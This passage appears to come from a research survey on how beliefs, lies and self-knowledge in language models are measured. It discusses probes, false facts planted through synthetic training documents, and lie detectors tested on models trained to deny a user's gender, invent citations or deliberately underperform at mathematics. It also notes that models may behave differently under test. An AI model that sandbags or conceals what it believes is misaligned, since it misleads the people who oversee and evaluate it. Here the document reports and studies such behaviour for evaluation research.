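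Much of this counts against using a probe in only one setting, so researchers could keep the probe and vary the setting. They could change the cost of the tent and the forecast one at a time, reading the activations after each change. A state that changed with the cost would be acceptance, and one that changed with the forecast would be a better candidate for belief. Lampinen and colleagues ran an experiment of this general kind, in which they read the same state across many contexts.

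Behavioural evidence is also limited. Bellot and colleagues proved that an AI's past choices are not always enough to predict what it would do in new conditions, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Friedman and Duede quote Goldstein and Levinstein's remark that researchers have "perfect internal access" to language models, but deny that this access would be enough. It does let researchers change one internal state while keeping the text the same, which they can't do by observing behaviour alone. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing, but think they will play the smaller role.

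Their best-supported claim is that researchers have to compare any candidate for a belief with something the model does. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed and used their written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Among 31 open models that were only told to lie, two kinds of probe and a detector based on output probabilities had worked better on more capable models. All three did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie. Another detector, which judged the written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 82%, but partly because Cooney's verification method favoured beliefs that appeared in that reasoning.

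## Experiments with beliefs planted by training

To test a lie detector, or any other measure of belief, researchers need an independent reason to expect a model to have one belief rather than another. Ordinary facts seldom provide such a reason. Cakes bake at about 350°F (177°C), most recipes in a model's training text give that figure, and the model repeats it. A probe that classifies the figure as correct could therefore be tracking the facts, the training text or the model's output.

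Planting a false belief helps researchers separate what a model believes from what is true. If they train a model on thousands of documents in which bakers recommend 450°F for cakes, they have reason to expect the model to believe this claim, and they know it is false. They can then check whether the model's answers and activations fit the planted claim or the truth.

Researchers can still be wrong about what a specially trained model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that working this out is much the same problem as working out what any model believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users with a particular name, for example, may have learned only a response to the name. Similarly, a dog that whines as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door.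 One test is whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, and researchers can vary a model's circumstances in a similar way.

### Models trained to make mistakes

In an early experiment, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight open models on 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". On addition questions, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the answer, so the model accepts 31 + 42 = 83 and rejects 31 + 42 = 73. The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's output matches the correct answer, then applied them to Bob's, where the two differ.

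In the middle layers, the probes' predictions mostly matched the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. On questions harder than any in its training, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained and tested on Alice's. In later layers, some probes' predictions matched the model's output instead.

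So the correct answer was still available inside the model while it output a wrong one. It is less clear that the model disbelieved its output, because some of the prompts asked what Bob thinks, such as whether he thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere. A model that has learned Bob's habits answers that question correctly by repeating his mistake.

### Three ways to plant a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to change what a model believes, not just what it outputs. They wrote 24 false facts in four classes of plausibility. Two classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends.

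| Class | Facts | Example | What the model had to go on already |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that contradicts it |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until age three or four | Specialist knowledge that contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some reports of what really happened |
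| After the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing about the event |

The cake fact is in the egregious class, perhaps because it comes with other odd advice, such as using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Each fact is a short story with supporting detail, which makes it more believable and helps clarify what else would be true if the fact were true.

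The researchers planted the facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods. The simplest was prompting. They had another model write 20 persuasive descriptions and used the one that worked best. They also edited the weights directly with a method called AlphaEdit, which finds where a model links a subject to one object and changes that link to another object, for instance replacing 350°F with 450°F. Finally, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the fact as true, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

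They then measured *belief depth*, their term for how much a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. Belief depth has three parts: generality, robustness and internal representation.

### Using a planted fact and defending it

*Generality* is whether the model applies the fact when the prompt doesn't mention it. To test this for the cake fact, the researchers asked for smart oven code, heat safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and ambiguous responses did not count.

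Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on these tests, although less so for egregious facts. Direct editing mostly failed. Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into many one-sentence edits, which did not combine into a coherent whole. In contrast, the experiment in which editing the Eiffel Tower's location changed a model's description of a walk to the tower required changing only a single association.

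*Robustness* is whether the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the planted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model, but egregious facts were again less robust. The model with the gravity fact used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A dispositionalist would say that this model has some of a believer's tendencies and lacks others.

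In tests of six facts planted in Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken the model's belief in them. Once, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice but still chose the planted figure, 450°F. This result may reflect the model's training more than the strength of its beliefs, because developers may never have trained it to question its beliefs when reasoning.

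A model might also do well on these tests by pretending. To check this, the researchers told an ordinary model to act as if the false facts were true. It answered direct questions as a believer would, but its score fell when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The scores of the models trained on documents fell much less, so those models were probably not just pretending.

The quality of the evidence had surprisingly little effect on what the models came to believe. In one variation, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and intended to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the most egregious claims, but training planted the others about as well as before. An interpreter who followed David Lewis and attributed to the models the beliefs that someone with the same evidence should hold would have been wrong.

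### What the probes found

To test *internal representation*, Slocum and colleagues first used a standard truth probe trained on true and false statements unrelated to the planted facts. They counted a success when the probe classified the planted answer as true and the correct answer as false. Prompting and synthetic documents both succeeded for most facts, but not the most egregious ones.

Facts given in the prompt therefore passed the standard probe, but the model abandoned them when challenged. Slocum and colleagues take this to mean that prompting never changed the model's underlying belief. That is one possible explanation. If it is right, the probe was measuring something other than belief, such as what the prompt required the model to treat as true.

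But a model can give up a claim under challenge even if it had believed it. A prompted model has one source for the cake fact, and the challenger is another, whereas a model trained on 40,000 documents has far more sources for it. In the terms that Li and colleagues used for coin tosses, the two beliefs could have the same content but very different weights. The probe results give this reading some support. When the researchers added the instruction to scrutinise its beliefs, the probe's agreement with prompted facts fell more than its agreement with facts from documents. The model's internal state seems to have changed along with its answers, which could mean either that the instance changed its mind or that it stopped playing a part. Smith and colleagues raise the same difficulty for lie detection, because a prompt intended to make a model lie may instead change what it believes.

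The researchers then built a stricter probe. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics that they had not planted. They trained each probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the one left out. Unlike the standard probe, these probes were trained on planted facts, so their training could search for any direction in the activations that marks planted falsehoods as false. The planted true facts served as a control, because without them a probe could succeed by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

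The stricter probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. For the ones it missed, the method found no single direction that separated the planted falsehood from a true statement.

The misses on later events are the less impressive result. Nothing in the model's original training contradicted a false report about events after its cutoff, so only the evaluator knew the report was false, and the model had no knowledge of the truth for a probe to find. The three earlier events are a better test because the original training text probably covered them, although a model with 8 billion parameters may not have learned what happened in each case.

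A probe's success is also hard to interpret. In a short summary, Slocum and colleagues write that accurate probes would suggest that the model "knows" which planted statements are false. But in the full paper, they caution that a model may represent a fact differently without disbelieving it. A person may likewise remember reading one fact in a tabloid and learning another at school, and believe both.

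There is evidence that the stricter probe relied on a difference of this kind. When the researchers broke its direction down into more interpretable features, they found some for false statements, as expected, but also some for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal or conventional something is. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting that a fact was presented as surprising. Removing the planted true facts from the probe's training let it use any trace of synthetic text and helped it catch more of the events before the cutoff.

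Planting a belief can also disturb others. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training on the cake documents shifted the probabilities models gave to other true-or-false statements. Probabilities near 0 or 1 moved most, towards the middle. Training on ordinary dialogue had no such effect, but training on mathematics did change the distribution of probabilities. If a measurement changes after a belief is planted, the change may therefore partly reflect a general shift in the model's confidence.

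To show that the model uses the state these probes measure, researchers would have to edit it and check whether the code for the oven went back to 350°F.

### Whether models trained to lie believe otherwise

Slocum's experiments were meant to make the model believe what it output, whereas work on lie detectors requires models that believe the opposite of what they output. Cooney and two co-authors at the UK's AI Security Institute count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false at the time. By this definition, a model trained to write that the sky is green is not lying if the training convinced it, or if it merely learned to produce the words.

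The researchers surveyed seven families of open models that others had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them had the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For three families, the developers had checked only the models' behaviour. The models in one of these three do badly on tests unless the prompt contains a password, but this behaviour could be a learned response to the password.

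Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. Methods that used only the model's outputs recovered the word, as did methods that used its activations. But Cooney finds it hard to rule out that such a model has learned which hints to give without representing the word itself. The strongest open case was a model trained to treat every user as female, or every user as male, while denying that it knew the user's gender. Its developers had shown that it applied the assumption to questions that did not mention gender. In new tests, however, the version trained to treat users as female assumed that the user was male 23% of the time.

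Asking the models does not solve this problem. Developers built many of them on Llama 3.3 70B. Before anyone had given that model a hidden objective, it said it had one in reply to 4 of 22 questions.

### Beliefs that show in written reasoning

The researchers therefore trained 13 models of their own from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models had seven hidden behaviours between them, including assuming the user's gender, inventing citations and deliberately doing badly at mathematics in English. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one model reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked directly, it reasoned that it knew the user's gender and should deny this, then did so.

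The researchers checked for the hidden belief mainly through this written reasoning, and discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. But they had produced the training examples by instructing a model to think explicitly about the belief, then trained on the results with the instructions removed. The model might therefore have learned to write sentences about the user's gender out of habit, and these might be no more connected to the rest of its calculation than its denial is.

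To test for this, the researchers wrote questions unlike those in training, where the belief was relevant but not asked about. The models that assumed a gender used that assumption on 60% of these questions when built on the older Qwen model and on 78% when built on the newer one. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new problems, including some presented as hedge fund interview puzzles. A model that holds a belief may still score below 100%, because it can often answer well without using the belief. These checks covered only three of the seven behaviours, so the evidence of belief for the other four comes mainly from the models' reasoning.

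The table compares three detectors on lies that models were prompted to tell and on lies told by the 13 trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector uses | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
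| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Activations when answering "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy makes the first two detectors look worse than they are. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. A detector that flags 1% of honest answers and 5% of lies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it gives most lies a higher score than most honest answers. The first two detectors' AUROC of 0.75 shows that their scores still contained some information about which answers were lies, and that the threshold was in the wrong place.

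Training caused only part of the decline. When the researchers gave an untrained Qwen model the original instructions about the user's gender, the detector that reads the reply and the one that uses output probabilities both scored close to chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from prompting or training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the trained models probably comes from the training.

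### The circle in verifying beliefs

A fourth detector, which judges the written reasoning, did well on the trained models partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney acknowledges this and describes a more general circularity. To show that a detector catches lies, researchers must first show that the model believes the opposite of what it outputs, which is already a form of lie detection. The test set therefore contains only lies that some method can detect, and the lies that matter most may not be detectable.

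This circularity also makes the other detectors' poor scores ambiguous. If the written reasoning reflects the model's beliefs, the probes missed real lies. If the reasoning is a habit acquired in training, some of the denials were not lies, and a perfect detector would not have flagged them. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities because its labels came from the reasoning.

Cooney distinguishes three kinds of evidence about a model's belief, which are the model's behaviour, its internals and how the belief got there, and does not claim that any of them is enough alone. Researchers plant beliefs to get the third kind, since a record of the training exists whether or not any detector works. But Slocum's results show that the record isn't enough, because the same training that planted some facts firmly left others fragile. Behavioural tests can also create the belief they are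 meant to detect. For example, an evaluator who begins the model's answer with part of the expected answer may be supplying the belief.

The kinds of evidence at least go wrong for different reasons. A model could have a habit of writing that the user is female and a separate habit of using feminine endings in French. But as the list of consequences grows, from verb endings to health advice, it becomes more plausible that they have a common source than that each is a separate habit. The bakery's maintenance budget is useful for the same reason, since nobody would train a model on that answer unless they had thought of the question.

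A detector that responds to something correlated with lying can still help an auditor decide where to look. But to claim that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has some hidden goal, an evaluator needs a detector that tracks the belief itself. Cooney concludes that current detectors are far from supporting such claims.

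## Experiments that compare inside and outside measurements

To read a model's activations, an evaluator needs a copy of its weights and, for most probes, labelled examples. This effort is worthwhile only if the activations provide information missing from outside evidence that is easier to get, such as the model's own outputs or the judgment of another model given the same question.

### A model's activations and its own outputs

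Gekhman and colleagues pair right answers with wrong ones and measure knowledge as the share of pairs in which a score ranks the right answer higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations does clearly better on this measure than any score computed from its outputs.

Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*. Two candidate answers are right, "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" (Eliot's real name), and three are wrong, "Jane Austen", "Charlotte Brontë" and "Thomas Hardy". That gives six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's output probabilities rank Eliot first, followed by Austen, Brontë, Evans and Hardy. Eliot ranks above all three wrong answers but Evans ranks above only Hardy, so the right answer ranks higher in four of the six pairs, a score of 0.67. A probe that ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones scores 1. The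 relative gap is then 50%, because 1 is 50% more than 0.67.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions that asked for a spouse, a manufacturer, a record label or an author. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another model to mark them, and added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where it had not come up. They then compared a linear probe with three output-based scores: the probability of producing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), for which the model judges an answer it is shown.

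The probe did best for every model and every type of question. It beat the best output-based score by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best of the output-based scores, so the models could often identify a right answer that they were unlikely to produce.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows how six answers ranked by Gemma's scores.

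| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

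The probe's perfect result depends only on the order of its scores. It barely separated "Volvo" from "BMW Group", giving the first an 8% chance of being right and the second 6.5%.

Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Across the three models, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one in 9% of questions even though the model had never produced it. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would be missing from only about 5% of samples of 1,000 attempts, so most of these answers were probably less likely than that.

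When Gekhman and colleagues chose the sampled answer that the probe scored highest, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the missing reference answers had been among the candidates, but adding them requires already knowing the correct answers.

### Whether the model or the probe has the knowledge

The probe learned from labelled answers, so it might have acquired some of the knowledge from them instead of reading it from the model. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts in the test questions out of the probe's training data. They also trained it mostly on questions that the model answers correctly, so that it would learn to detect a distinction the model already makes. A linear probe also has little capacity to memorise facts. The measure compares answers to the same question, so detecting that a question is easy doesn't raise the probe's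 score.

The probe is therefore unlikely to have supplied the facts, but it could have learned general rules. Product names often include the manufacturer's name, for instance, so a probe might learn to favour answers that repeat a word from the question, as both right answers about the bus do. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while P(True) had no such training. An output-based method with similar training might close part of the gap.

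Even if the answer is in the activations, it may not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein count a state as a belief only if the model uses it, and an answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts seems to have little influence on what the model writes. However, P(True) ranked "Volvo Buses" joint first, so some of this information reaches the output when the model is asked a different question. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Someone who can't recall an actor's name may still recognize it in a list.

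### Models that predict which answers are right

If a model's activations give better results than its outputs, that doesn't show that that model's activations are needed, because another model might judge the answers just as well. A model has *privileged access* if it, or someone reading its activations, can predict something about it better than any outside observer can.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, looked for this advantage in predictions of whether an answer is right. They define a correctness model as any system that estimates the probability that an answer to a question is correct. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions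 about Llama 78.2%.

These accuracies are about what always predicting success would give, since Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly. AUROC is more informative here, and for predicting Llama's success it was also nearly equal, at 0.747 for Llama and 0.753 for Qwen. For predicting Qwen's success, it was 0.763 for Qwen and 0.732 for Llama. Qwen was therefore slightly better at predicting both models, which suggests greater general ability rather than self-knowledge.

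When the predictors could also see Llama's answer, Qwen judged it correctly 84.4% of the time and Llama 80.7%. Qwen knows more of the material, so it can check Llama's answers against its own knowledge. The outside model also did better without any training. Mistral 7B's judgments of its own answers had an AUROC of 0.633, while Qwen3 8B's judgments of them had an AUROC of 0.844.

Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B on the records of eight models. Qwen predicted whether Llama 3 70B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True), although Llama is nearly nine times Qwen's size. An evaluator who only wants accurate confidence figures therefore has good reason to use a well-trained outside observer. But a model could still have some private information about its own success, even if the observer's knowledge of the subject outweighed it in these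 tests.

### Questions on which two models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such ties can arise because models tend to answer the same questions correctly. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using activations from the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one probe used the model's own activations and others used another model's activations for the same question. On the full test sets, the probes that used the model's own activations had no consistent advantage.

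The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Gemma and Llama were both right on 450 of 1,000 questions and both wrong on 350, an observer who could tell only whether Llama would succeed could predict the same result for Gemma and be right 800 times.

To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on the *disagreement subset*, the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. On those 200 questions, the observer who knows only about Llama would be wrong about Gemma every time. The researchers still trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could succeed by predicting the other model's result and reversing it.

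On the disagreement subset, probes trained on each model's own activations did better than the best outside probe on all three sets of factual questions, closing about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. In a version of the test that included the larger Qwen3 32B, using Gemma's own activations raised the AUROC on one set of trivia questions by 0.034, from about 0.50 to 0.53. The difference was statistically significant, but an AUROC of 0.53 is little better than guessing.

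In mathematics, a model's own activations gave no advantage over other models' activations, which usually did better on one set of school-level problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model remembers, while success in mathematics depends more on how hard the problem is for any model. The advantage on factual questions appeared only about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts.

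The result for mathematics may also be due to timing, because the researchers read the activations before the model had started working through the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models usually can't predict their final answer at that stage, so the activations may hold little private information until later.

Using only disagreements also has a drawback. If Llama's activations contain a signal of Llama's own success, a probe trained on all the questions learns to treat that signal as a sign that Gemma will succeed too. On the disagreement subset, the signal always points the wrong way, because Gemma fails whenever Llama succeeds and succeeds whenever Llama fails. This lowers the probe's accuracy beyond the effect of removing its shortcut. A gap therefore shows that at least one model's activations contain information specific to that model, but it may exaggerate what an evaluator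 gains by reading the target's own activations.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that the greater difficulty of the disagreement questions doesn't explain the gap by itself, because it should hurt all the probes equally, and the outside probes were hurt more. But misleading signals would also hurt the outside probes more. And an evaluator can't pick out the disagreements in advance, since that requires knowing which model is right.

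These findings are compatible with those of Xiao and colleagues. On a normal mix of questions, a strong observer can match or beat a model's predictions about itself, even if the model's activations contain a little extra information about which facts it remembers.

### Models that predict their own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own replies. An evaluator can check these predictions by running the model, whereas predictions about correctness depend on facts outside the model. In one task, a model has to give the second character of what it would write to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

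In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, so the advantage in self-prediction did not come from one model being more capable. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

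They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's replies. GPT-4o received no further training in self-prediction, but its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had not simply memorised facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by simulation. In one pass through the network, it would work out its reply internally and then extract the requested feature, such as the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review, since they could not work out the whole reply in one pass. Simulation would be a limited form of privileged access. A person can likewise find out what they would say by starting to say it, without having a belief about it beforehand.

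The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would change an answer after a question like "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a more general objection. Two models trained on different data may predict each other poorly just because they are different, so a model's advantage in predicting itself need not come from introspection. Having each model predict the other doesn't rule this out. A better observer would be a model very similar to the target, since it would behave mostly the same way without having access to the target's activations.

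### Explanations and changes to the prompt

People more often ask a model why it gave an answer than what the second character of its reply would be. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how useful the explanations are. A model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model then predicted how the first would judge a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

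gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Some explanations misled the predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

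To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. In all five families, the model's own explanations produced a larger gain than the substitutes, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from having a plausible explanation, whichever model wrote it.

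The remainder could come from habits the model acquired in training rather than from the model observing its own reasoning. For example, training may lead a model both to give a lot of weight to age in general and to mention age in its explanations. The outside explainer had seen only one case and one answer, so it could not learn the model's habits.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to find odd behaviour, mostly in real conversations, and test what caused it. In one case, 26 of 30 replies from Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. After the system renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies contained the error. From thousands of such tests, the researchers built a set of questions about whether a particular edit would change a model's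 behaviour.

They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer these questions about themselves and about each other, using 23,944 examples each time. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. Both matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit.

The researchers also gave Opus three tools for reading the target's activations, including an activation oracle. Opus's AUROC in predicting Gemma was 0.814 with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but seldom connected them. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions included a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

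Activation oracles had done better at finding secret words in specially trained models. A secret word stands out in the activations because it appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the causes of these behaviours were in the text Opus could already read.

### Inserting a thought into the activations

In the tests so far, nobody knew in advance what a model would find if it could observe its own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by adding a known concept to the activations. To represent a word such as "poetry", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when a prompt asked about poetry and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might insert a thought, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one.

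A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing a thought before writing the inserted word, and then identified the thought correctly. Otherwise the model could have inferred the insertion from its own text, as any reader could. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and reported no thoughts in 100 trials without an insertion. The insertions did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain its reports.

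Failures were more common. In one, after an insertion of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The inserted state had affected what the model said, but its report about itself was still inaccurate.

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. The model called the word an accident when asked about it. When Lindsey also inserted "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so someone who saw only the text could not have predicted the different answers.

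*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the insertion experiment on large open models. The models could tell that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify the inserted concept, and they sometimes made one up. They may therefore be detecting a disturbance more than reading its content.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found no false alarms across a variety of prompts and traced the ability to post-training. Detection improved by about 50% when the researchers removed the activation directions associated with refusing requests, so models may sometimes fail to report what they could detect.

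None of these experiments shows that a model can report its own credences. To test that, researchers could edit an internal state they think represents confidence in an answer and check whether the model's stated confidence changes before it has written anything that reveals the edit.

### Which results can stand together

Some of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the model had to predict and how much its rival knew.

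| Experiment | What has to be predicted | What the outside observer has | Advantage of the model itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiao and colleagues | Whether an answer is right | Training on the model's record | None consistently |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Whether an answer will be right | Another model's activations | Small, on facts only |
| Binder and colleagues | A feature of a short reply | Training on the model's record | 13 to 17 percentage points |
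| Mayne and colleagues | The model's answer to a similar case | One case and the model's answer | 1.7 to 4.3 points of gain |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes behaviour | Training on the model's record | None |

Models may predict themselves by simulation, which could explain why Binder found a large advantage and Karvonen found none. A model can work out a one-word reply in a single pass, but to simulate the effect of an edit it would have to work out two replies, often long ones. Binder's negative result on whether Llama would change its answer under questioning fits this explanation.

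The results on explanations can also be reconciled. An advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points on Mayne's scale is roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points of accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues tested each model on about 1,400 or 1,500 questions. With that many questions, chance shifts measured accuracy by about one point, so they could easily have missed an advantage of that size. Training the observer on the model's record may also have removed the advantage.

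The table omits Lindsey's experiments because they didn't compare the model with an outside observer. They indicate that a model can sometimes report a fact about its activations that its text doesn't reveal, which gives it an advantage over people who see only the text. It probably has no advantage over someone who reads the activations directly, since a probe should easily detect any insertion strong enough for the model to notice, and the best model missed about four in five insertions.

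Karvonen and colleagues report a conflicting result from another group, which used the same two 8-billion-parameter models but did find privileged access in a narrower test, where the only edit was to remove a hint from the prompt. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that with more varied questions a model needs much more training before any private information becomes useful. Repeating their comparison with several times as many examples would help show which explanation is right.
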